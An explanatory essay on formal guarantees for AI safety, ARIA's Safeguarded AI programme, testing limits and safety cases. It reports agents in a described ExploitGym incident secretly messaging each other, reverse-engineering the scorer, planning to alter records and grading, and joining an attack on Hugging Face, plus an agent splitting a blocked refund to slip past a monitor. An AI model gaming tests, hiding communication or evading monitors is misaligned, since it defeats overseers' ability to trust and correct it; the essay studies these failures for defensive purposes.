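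Imagine a network that sets the hourly dose for a drug pump in a hospital. The specification is that the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood never exceeds 10 milligrams per litre. According to the world model, the body keeps between 50% and 80% of the drug already in the blood for another hour, and a dose of d milligrams adds between d/60 and d/30 milligrams per litre. If the concentration is now c, the highest it can reach in an hour is

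0.8c + d/30

Suppose c is 6. If the network proposes 150 milligrams, the highest possible result is 4.8 + 5 = 9.8, so the pump delivers the dose. If it proposes 180 milligrams, the result could be 10.8, so the verifier rejects the dose and a simpler, more cautious controller takes over. Many patients could have taken 180 milligrams safely, so the verifier rejects some useful doses, but its guarantee covers every patient the model describes, however the network arrived at its proposal.

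Dalrymple and colleagues graded the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with all assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
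| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks on the system from outside | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least measures how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. The top level for specifications amounts to full alignment, which the framework doesn't require. A high grade for one component cannot make up for a low grade in another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, shows only that the simulator predicts no harm.

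Their proposed applications vary just as much. One is translating programs from C into Rust, where the C program largely defines what the Rust program should do, as source code does for a compiler's output. Another is a household robot that has to ensure "no harm comes to humans", and a third is a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate. For the robot and the climate agent, somebody would have to write most of the specification and the world model from scratch.

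### The stronger claim of 2023

Eight months earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had called proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro wanted hardware that would run a program only if it came with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys the rules. They gave the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a virus. Under their plan, the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would fail at every stage.

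Tegmark and Omohundro also expected that powerful systems with such proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings looked "far too messy" to verify. A network would learn a method through training, AI tools would extract that method as ordinary code, and the code would replace the network. They argued that little would be lost, because networks are powerful because of how well they learn rather than how they run once trained.

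Dalrymple and colleagues mostly keep the network and check its output, whereas this plan comes close to the neats' original aim of building intelligent systems from explicit, justified parts. Learning would supply the knowledge that people failed to write by hand. The plan depends on extracting that knowledge from the network, and there is little evidence that this can be done. Gross and colleagues found that even a network that picks the largest of four numbers is hard to describe both briefly and exactly. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that an AI might need general intelligence before it could turn its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. Two years later, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) was still conjecturing that people will be able to extract a larger share of what networks have learned as the networks become more intelligent.

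The word "only" is also hard to defend. Tegmark and Omohundro based the claim partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof only if the axioms already contain the relevant facts. They were right that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, but an AI doesn't need to do so to cause harm that lies outside the model. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues, who included both men, made a more modest claim, treating guarantees as one part of a portfolio and allowing that there might be other ways to obtain them.

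### How model error limits a guarantee

Suppose that the patient on the pump also takes a second drug, which slows the body's removal of the first, so that 95% of it remains after an hour. Nobody put this in the world model. The verifier approves 150 milligrams as before, and the concentration reaches

0.95 × 6 + 5 = 10.7

which breaks the specification, although the proof contains no mistake.

Let p be the probability of harm that someone has proved for the case where the model is right, and q the probability that the model omits something vital. If nothing is known about what happens in that case, we have to allow for certain harm, so

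P(harm) ≤ (1 − q)p + q

With a proved probability of one in a million and a 1% chance of a vital omission, the bound is 0.01000099, or about 1%. Improving the proved probability to one in a billion leaves the bound at about 1%, while halving the chance of an omission lowers it to about 0.5%. The true risk may be much lower, because many omissions do no harm, but this can't be established from the proof. The 1% figure has to come from tests, the record of similar models, or somebody's judgement, because it can't be derived from the proof either.

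Errors also build up over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A system proved safe for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the system acts once a second and ε is one in a million, this comes to 99.6% for an hour, 92% for a day and 55% for a week. The paper suggests verifying the system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes again. That helps if new measurements correct the model between periods. If they don't, multiplying the 99.6% for each of the week's 168 hours gives the same 55%.

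Dalrymple and colleagues answered the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. In the pump case, a range of 50% to 95% would have stopped the harmful dose, but the designers would have needed some reason to widen the range. They also argued that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

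Their best answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator who reads the pump's model can ask about other drugs, which is harder with a network that has only passed its tests. But an explicit list of assumptions can be incomplete.

### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against these proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 framework, quoted and answered him at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). Dickson's main objection was that proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers had verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but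 nobody had proved that the craft would land.

Ammann accepted that a guarantee concerns a model, but replied that a model can be true without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 40. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, which Dickson had thought necessary. The pump's model is of this kind, because it limits what a patient's concentration can be without predicting it.

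This is a good answer where people know which quantities matter, but it is less convincing elsewhere, because a model loose enough to include every surprise will rule out almost every action. Ammann also cited a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. This shows that a simplified model can be good enough to win at table tennis, but Ammann acknowledged that nobody had certified a limit on the model's error, which a safety guarantee would need.

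The two sides disagreed most sharply about DNA. Dickson held that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating the whole human body. Ammann proposed a narrower test that would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells to work out whether the virus could enter a cell. If it could not, it would not infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepted for the sake of caution. It would also miss a virus that kills crops, so the guarantee would cover only human infection, not other harms.

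Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 framework. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that formal methods should be one of several approaches to AI safety, but that their advocates claim too much. He argued that even a small language model is far too large to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agreed, but pointed out that their proposals check what the model produces and don't need a proof about its weights.

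Hatfield-Dodds also objected that a world model and a specification don't solve the problem, because somebody then has to show that they match reality. He would rather people spent the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause trouble. He thought proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Omohundro replied, in a comment under Ammann's post, that engineers already deal with a complicated world by designing things that are simple to reason about. He said that he and Tegmark had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This is much more practical, since comparing a sequence with a list needs no biology. But the critics were responding to a stronger claim that the two had made. In 2023 Tegmark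 and Omohundro had written that the AI designing molecules would refuse any design not "provably safe for humans". The 2024 framework also includes an AI that would verify whether a sequence's risk stays below a set bound.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubted that verified software could replace AI agents. He expected hand-checkable code to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He added that if a company releases an AI that only answers questions, a user can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro agreed that this is easy and saw it as a reason to protect the infrastructure that such agents would attack.

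In a rejoinder to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's own account of where the approach applies gives this some support. She thought it suited electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for a domain as open as natural language. Chatbots and the agents built on them are the AI systems most people now use.

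Hatfield-Dodds was less fair about monitoring. He thought it was a good idea, but one that would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and a monitor checks whether it is. A sensor in the patient's blood could show after 20 minutes that the drug was clearing too slowly. Still, "guaranteed" is a misleading name for a system that needs the sensor, and one supporter in the same discussion agreed it was a misnomer.

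Dickson also pointed out that a buyer has to know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes. Ammann suggested cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, although the hardware itself would then have to be trusted. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications, which he considered harder. Ammann replied that AI assistants would soon draft models and find counterexamples for people to review.

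Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was premature, since the framework was less than a year old and ARIA was already funding projects to test it.

### What ARIA planned and what it did

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. According to a later summary by Ammann, the original thesis of early 2024 was that the programme would show advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in places such as electricity grids. The demonstrations would then help build a political consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that checks each output.

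The work had three strands. The first would produce mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs. In the second, ARIA would award £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow. The third would apply the results to energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications and similar domains.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for the main award were due to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none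 of the applicants, and ARIA ended the strand after its chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

ARIA then narrowed the applications strand to cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round for physical systems such as energy networks. A further reason for this change was that, in ARIA's view, rapid progress had disproved the strand's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A safe way to deploy AI offers less protection if anyone can download a dangerous model and run it without the gatekeeper.

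Some of the physical projects continued to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes those people described. Building a world model requires this kind of work, and much of it consists of asking people what happens.

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann's new programme thesis, moves the £18 million to the tools, which are meant to let large groups of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs while people audit the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications as AI takes over the proofs, and funds research on how people can review those specifications. Ammann also acknowledges that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme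 now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into.

ARIA dropped part of its formal programme's ambitious original aim within two years, but it cites fast AI progress and fading hope of international consensus, not a failure of proof. If that account is right, the change is not a victory for the displacement reading. The account deserves some caution, because an agency has an interest in describing a change of plan as a response to events. But the spending supports it, since Dalrymple and Ammann would be unlikely to have spent another £18 million on tools for formal methods if they had lost confidence in them. Because ARIA stopped the gatekeeper work before the main award, the programme has produced no evidence about whether the gatekeeper would have worked.

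The change fits the division-of-labour reading better. Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, the parts of a power grid. Such a firewall would limit what a hostile AI could do without proving anything about that AI, much as seL4 confined unverified software in DARPA's helicopter. Urgency also influenced the choice, because Dalrymple thought software would give results sooner than physical systems. The change therefore doesn't show that physical guarantees are impossible.

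The programme still depends partly on alignment. Ammann lists as an open question whether the best models will remain "reasonably steerable" until 2030. An uncooperative model would be less useful for writing proofs, even if a checker caught its invalid steps. Dalrymple hoped that proof would also give AI companies a training signal that is harder for models to cheat than tests, though models could still exploit a weak specification.

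According to its *Safeguarded AI* page in early December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team would attack each finished system. ARIA had closed its first cybersecurity call on 1 July but had not yet named the winners. The attacks will be a fairer test than a count of proofs, because attackers can look for harms that the specification left out.

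### Specifications for AI agents

An agent built on a language model is harder to constrain than a firewall, because it chooses its own sequence of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for such agents, and found no system that gives formal guarantees for a whole task.

They consider the specification the main bottleneck. People state requirements in ordinary language, and researchers often use a language model to translate them into a formal one. The translations usually have correct syntax, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a standard language for planning problems had the right meaning.

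A small example shows how a translation can go wrong. Take the rule "log in before reading customer records". One possible translation is

F login

where F means "at some point". The formula is well formed, but an agent that reads the records and logs in afterwards satisfies it. A better attempt is

(not read) U login

which means that no reading happens until a login does. An agent can still log in, log out and then read the records. A verifier would correctly approve both agents, and someone who saw only its verdict would believe that the rule held.

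The figure comes from a single benchmark, and the review covers work from 2022 onwards, so current models may do better. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They also included preprints, and one person did the original screening, though a later check by three of them showed good agreement.

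Enforcement has a different weakness. In one study of household agents, a monitor that checked actions as they happened reduced unsafe ones by about 65%. In another study, where agents handled transactions for customers, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another. For instance, an agent that needs approval for refunds over £100 could respond to a blocked refund of £300 by issuing three of £100, each of which obeys the rule.

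Dantas and colleagues call this loss of useful work the "verifier tax". If other studies confirm the effect, it limits the division-of-labour reading. Verified software around an agent can block particular actions, but it can't make the agent good at finding safe ones, and users may switch off a safeguard that leaves most tasks undone. Rules about whole plans would catch the three refunds, but somebody would first have to think of that trick or formally state the limit's purpose.

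### Predictions and outcomes

By late 2025, according to a summary of Tegmark's talk, AI's success rate at verifying existing programs had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When models had to write a program as well as its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean. In *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, a notice for a talk on benchmarks, Lummis (2026) still cautioned that the most impressive AI proofs were of mathematical theorems and that the techniques did not carry over directly to software. The 123 libraries Anthropic announced that October have weakened this objection.

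| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Tegmark and Omohundro | AI may soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people | Largely right, at least for simple security properties |
| Early 2024 | Dalrymple, for ARIA | Demonstrations will help build a consensus to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | ARIA now thinks timely consensus less likely and has changed its aim |
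| 2024 | Dalrymple, for ARIA | Dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available | Wrong, in ARIA's own judgement |
| May 2024 | Dalrymple and colleagues | Progress in AI will make good specifications easier to write | Unsettled; most translations on one benchmark had the wrong meaning |
| 2024 | Dickson | AI will help with proofs sooner than with models and specifications | Right so far |
| 2024 | Dickson | No strong guarantees soon for drones, DNA machines or chatbots | Consistent with the 2026 review, which found none for whole tasks by language-model agents |
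| 2024 | Hatfield-Dodds | Nobody will make a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked by the end of 2026 | Not yet due, but the other side put its chance below 10% |
| November 2025 | Dalrymple | Many abilities that the cancelled strand was to develop will arrive anyway | Right for writing proofs; unclear for world models |

The advocates' predictions were most accurate about proofs, while the critics' were most accurate about the assumptions that proofs depend on. Most of the predictions are too vague to score strictly, because "soon" has no date and people can disagree about what counts as a strong guarantee.

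In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, against a provably secure lock, and a supporter of provable safety accepted. The terms required at least three working copies, a thousand possible keys and a public design. A lock is a good test because it is small and has a clear purpose, yet a proof about it has to describe metal, friction and anything a burglar might put in the keyhole. The supporter later lowered the odds because no relevant project had started in six months. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be weak evidence about whether such a proof is possible.

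## Safety cases and the limits of testing

Developers of language models have no gatekeeper like the one ARIA planned, but they must still decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. Many researchers want them to justify that decision with a safety case, which can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement in one argument.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain was the first country to formally introduce safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) traces their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had been following lists of safety rules, and critics came to think that this did not make them examine their own systems thoroughly. A safety case requires the company itself to argue that its particular plant or aircraft is safe.

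A claim is a statement that the company wants others to accept. The evidence may be a proof, a test result or an inspection, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each directly. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so the main claim has to be explicit.

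Suppose a company wants an agent built on a language model to write and run code on its network. The main claim is that the agent will not destroy the company's backups during its first year. Part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The storage system refuses every change that lacks a valid key | A computer-checked proof about the storage software | A fault in the hardware, or in code that the proof takes for granted |
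| The agent has no key | An inspection of the machines it runs on | A key that somebody left in an old log file |
| The agent will not try to talk staff into giving it a key | 3,000 simulated conversations without such an attempt | An agent that can tell a simulation from a real conversation |

The argument is that the agent cannot destroy the backups without changing them, cannot change them without a key, and neither has a key nor will get one. A proof suits the claim about storage because the requirement is exact and the software is fixed. Nobody knows how to prove the claim about talking to staff, because it covers everything a network might write in an open-ended conversation, so the company has to rely on tests.

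The argument also has a gap. An engineer with a key might run a script that the agent wrote, and the script might delete the backups. The main claim would then be false even though every claim in the table was true. The company could repair the case by having someone review the agent's scripts or by keeping another copy of the backups offline.

### What a clean test record can establish

The 3,000 conversations support a weaker conclusion than people tend to expect. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

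(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the agent never tries to obtain a key in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the rate of such attempts is one in 1,000. If it then has 50,000 conversations with staff in a year, the tests cannot rule out about 50 attempts.

The same formula works for running time, so after t hours without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3/t per hour. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known requirement of this kind, that a civil airliner should have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To support that by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds,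 because even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion. Testers would have to run it for 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure, or for 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

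Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the common faults turn up early and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, since a developer can run many copies at once, faster than real time. Butler and Finelli allowed for this, calculating that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A large AI company might be able to run three billion short conversations, which would bring the bound down to one failure in a billion. But at that rate, a service that handles a billion conversations a day could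 still fail once a day.

Somebody also has to judge the three billion results, and Butler and Finelli noted that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. If testers notice only a fraction s of the failures, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

so a judge who misses half of them doubles it. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and no number of tests gives any bound at all. The formula also requires the tests to resemble later use, and an attacker can make sure that they don't.

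### Track records, proofs and second monitors

Could other evidence close the gap? Littlewood and Strigini examined this with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's initial belief and revise it as evidence comes in. They considered an observer who begins with, in effect, no opinion about a program and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

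t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Anyone who expects it to last a million hours must have had good reasons to expect this before the test began.

A developer's track record is only weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If all n earlier products succeeded and we start with no opinion about the developer's methods, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten AI models without a disaster would give 11/12, or about 92%. Even that estimate assumes the eleventh model is like the other ten, but companies release new models because they can do things the old ones could not.

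Proof can supply much stronger reasons, at least for some parts of a system. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for software that solves small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are now good candidates. Littlewood and Strigini's more basic reservation, which Barwise had also raised, was that a proof covers a model rather than the thing itself. The faults that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified software support this.

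Another option is to add safeguards until no single one has to be very reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power at that time, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection than that had to have separate safety mechanisms.

But we can't simply multiply the failure rates of two safeguards. Imagine two monitors that look for harmful actions by an AI agent. One harmful action in 100 is hard to recognise. Each monitor misses a tenth of the hard ones and catches all the rest, so it misses one harmful action in 1,000. Multiplying suggests that both will miss one in a million. In fact they both miss

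1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

which is 100 times as many, because they have trouble with the same cases. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found this effect in programs that separate teams had written for the same task. Two monitors trained on similar data may well have even more blind spots in common. A verified lock on the backups is a better partner for a monitor, because whatever makes an action hard to recognise has no effect on the lock. This favours the division-of-labour reading, at least for harms that a lock can prevent.

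### Agents that study the scorer

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 gave reason to doubt this. The company ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

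METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research study the agents' messages and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right flag without doing the task.

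The agents went further because the published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect a second check, in which the scorer would read the record of each agent's actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents organised projects to get round it by replacing the target programs, altering the records or tampering with the grading. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

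Some details may be wrong, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and did much of the analysis with AI agents, which they called often unreliable. The agents in the incident behaved badly during the test itself, so it isn't a case of agents behaving well in a test and badly afterwards. But they tried to work out what the scorer would see and to change their records to suit it, and an unsafe system would need the same skills to pass a safety test.

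An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test reduces s in the formula above, and s is zero if the agent always recognises tests. The incident also weakens the formula's other assumptions. Agents that exchange results are not independent trials, and in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had made at least one action look like a different one, although only on a small scale.

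Cheating can greatly change a test result even when everyone knows about it. In June 2026, METR estimated the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July runs, could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to the technology news site eWeek (July 2026).

The proof about the storage system doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every request an agent could send, whether or not the agent knows it is being watched. As models get better at recognising tests, there is more reason to use proofs wherever people can state the requirement and verify the software. However, the storage proof doesn't support the claim about talking to staff, where more evidence is most needed.

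### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the air force had left the work entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers. Very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with 40%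 of the risks, including the fatal one, still not properly dealt with. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire-suppression system where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

Passages of the review quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* blame the poor safety case on a widespread assumption, shared by the people who wrote it, that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became a box-ticking exercise. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

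So the review is evidence against careless safety cases, not against safety cases in general, which Haddon-Cave still calls invaluable. He wanted them to be shorter and written with the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because an author trying to show that a system is safe tends to look for reasons to think it is. A company that has invested heavily in a new AI model has the same temptation.

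### Fallacies, confidence scores and formal arguments

Bad reasoning also appears in other safety cases. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied three industrial safety cases and found that logical fallacies were common enough to be significant. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), a later version of the work, sorted such fallacies into types so that reviewers could look for them, including circular arguments, words that change their meaning and the omission of key evidence. Three cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are across industry, but they were real documents rather than exercises.

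Some researchers hoped to make the reviewer's judgement more exact by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. In a 2017 paper, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found that the inventors of such methods had usually defended them with an example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, not with experiments or historical evidence. Graydon and Holloway then produced examples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and they recommended against relying on the methods without further validation.

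A very simple method shows how this can happen. Suppose we are 95% confident in each claim in the backup case, treat the claims as independent, and multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

Now the company notices the problem with scripts and adds a claim that an engineer will review them, also with 95% confidence. The total falls to 0.81 even though the case has improved, so an author who wanted a high score would do better to leave the problem unaddressed.

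Engineers also disagree about whether to write a safety case's argument in formal logic. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, has argued for doing so because a computer could then confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, and reviewers could focus on whether the premises are true. Critics reply that fewer people can read formal logic, so the engineers and operators who know the system best might no longer be able to spot mistakes. Neither side has much experimental evidence.

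Formal logic would help with some of the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues listed. In the backup case, it would force the author to decide whether "the agent changes the backups" includes a change made by a script that the agent wrote and a person ran. A checker would reject the argument under the broader meaning, which would show the author the gap, but it would accept the argument under the narrower meaning and leave the gap in place. Logic also could not have revealed that fuel leaked near a hot pipe in the Nimrod. To learn that, the people preparing the Nimrod safety case needed to ask those who maintained the aircraft.

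### Safety cases for frontier AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For systems much more powerful than today's, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers, though someone would first have to show that the advisers deserved this trust.

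Inability is the easiest claim to argue, but the argument stops holding as models improve. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and their collaborators published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They divided that claim into specific ways a model might help an attacker, and then into tests of each. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that evidence about how modern AI behaves has to come from measurement rather than proof, because its inner workings are so opaque.

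In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that leading models were not yet able to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developer doesn't share. They based this inability argument on tests of whether the models could reason about human oversight and get round it, which the models could not yet do well enough to cause such harm. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents were altering their own records to deceive a scorer. These were different models from another company, so the earlier conclusion may well have been right at the time. But an inability argument can evidently go out of date in little more than a year.

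A control argument is meant to hold even if the model would do harm given the chance. In January 2025 the institute and Redwood Research sketched one for an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secrets. In the sketch, testers build models that try to leak data and measure how often the safeguards catch them. This partly avoids the problem of a model that behaves well only under test, because the testers make the model misbehave on purpose. The argument still holds only if the testers are at least as good at getting data out as the real agent would be. Verified software could strengthen this kind of argument most easily, since access control is one of the safeguards.

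In 2025 the institute sketched an argument for trustworthiness that includes mathematics. It relies on debate, a training method in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question and a less able judge picks the winner. In an idealised setting, theorems show that honest answers can win even on questions that the judge could not settle alone. The theorems support only one step of the argument, which also needs empirical evidence that training produces good debaters, that a good debater is mostly honest, and that the model stays honest once people use it. The argument also applies only where some errors are acceptable, which rules out uses in which a single bad action would be a disaster.

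Developers have begun to publish safety arguments about their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage the work of the people using them in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. It published another on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In both reports Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, based on tests, monitoring and limits to what the models could do. METR reviewed the pilot report and agreed with its overall conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. Neither report contains a proof that the model won't commit sabotage, and the "very low" estimate can't be checked against the 3/n rule because it isn't a number.

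These reports are also harder to write than a safety case for a lift or an aircraft, because that kind of safety case covers one use in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* accepts that a model will often be released generally, to many people who use it for whatever they like. Any list of the ways it could do harm is then likely to be incomplete. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that a safety case should begin with a system's development and continue until its retirement. A report written only for a model's release would not cover the months of training and testing, when harm can also occur. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

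### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws covering the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
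| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published summaries of risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Mathematical proof | No | No | No |

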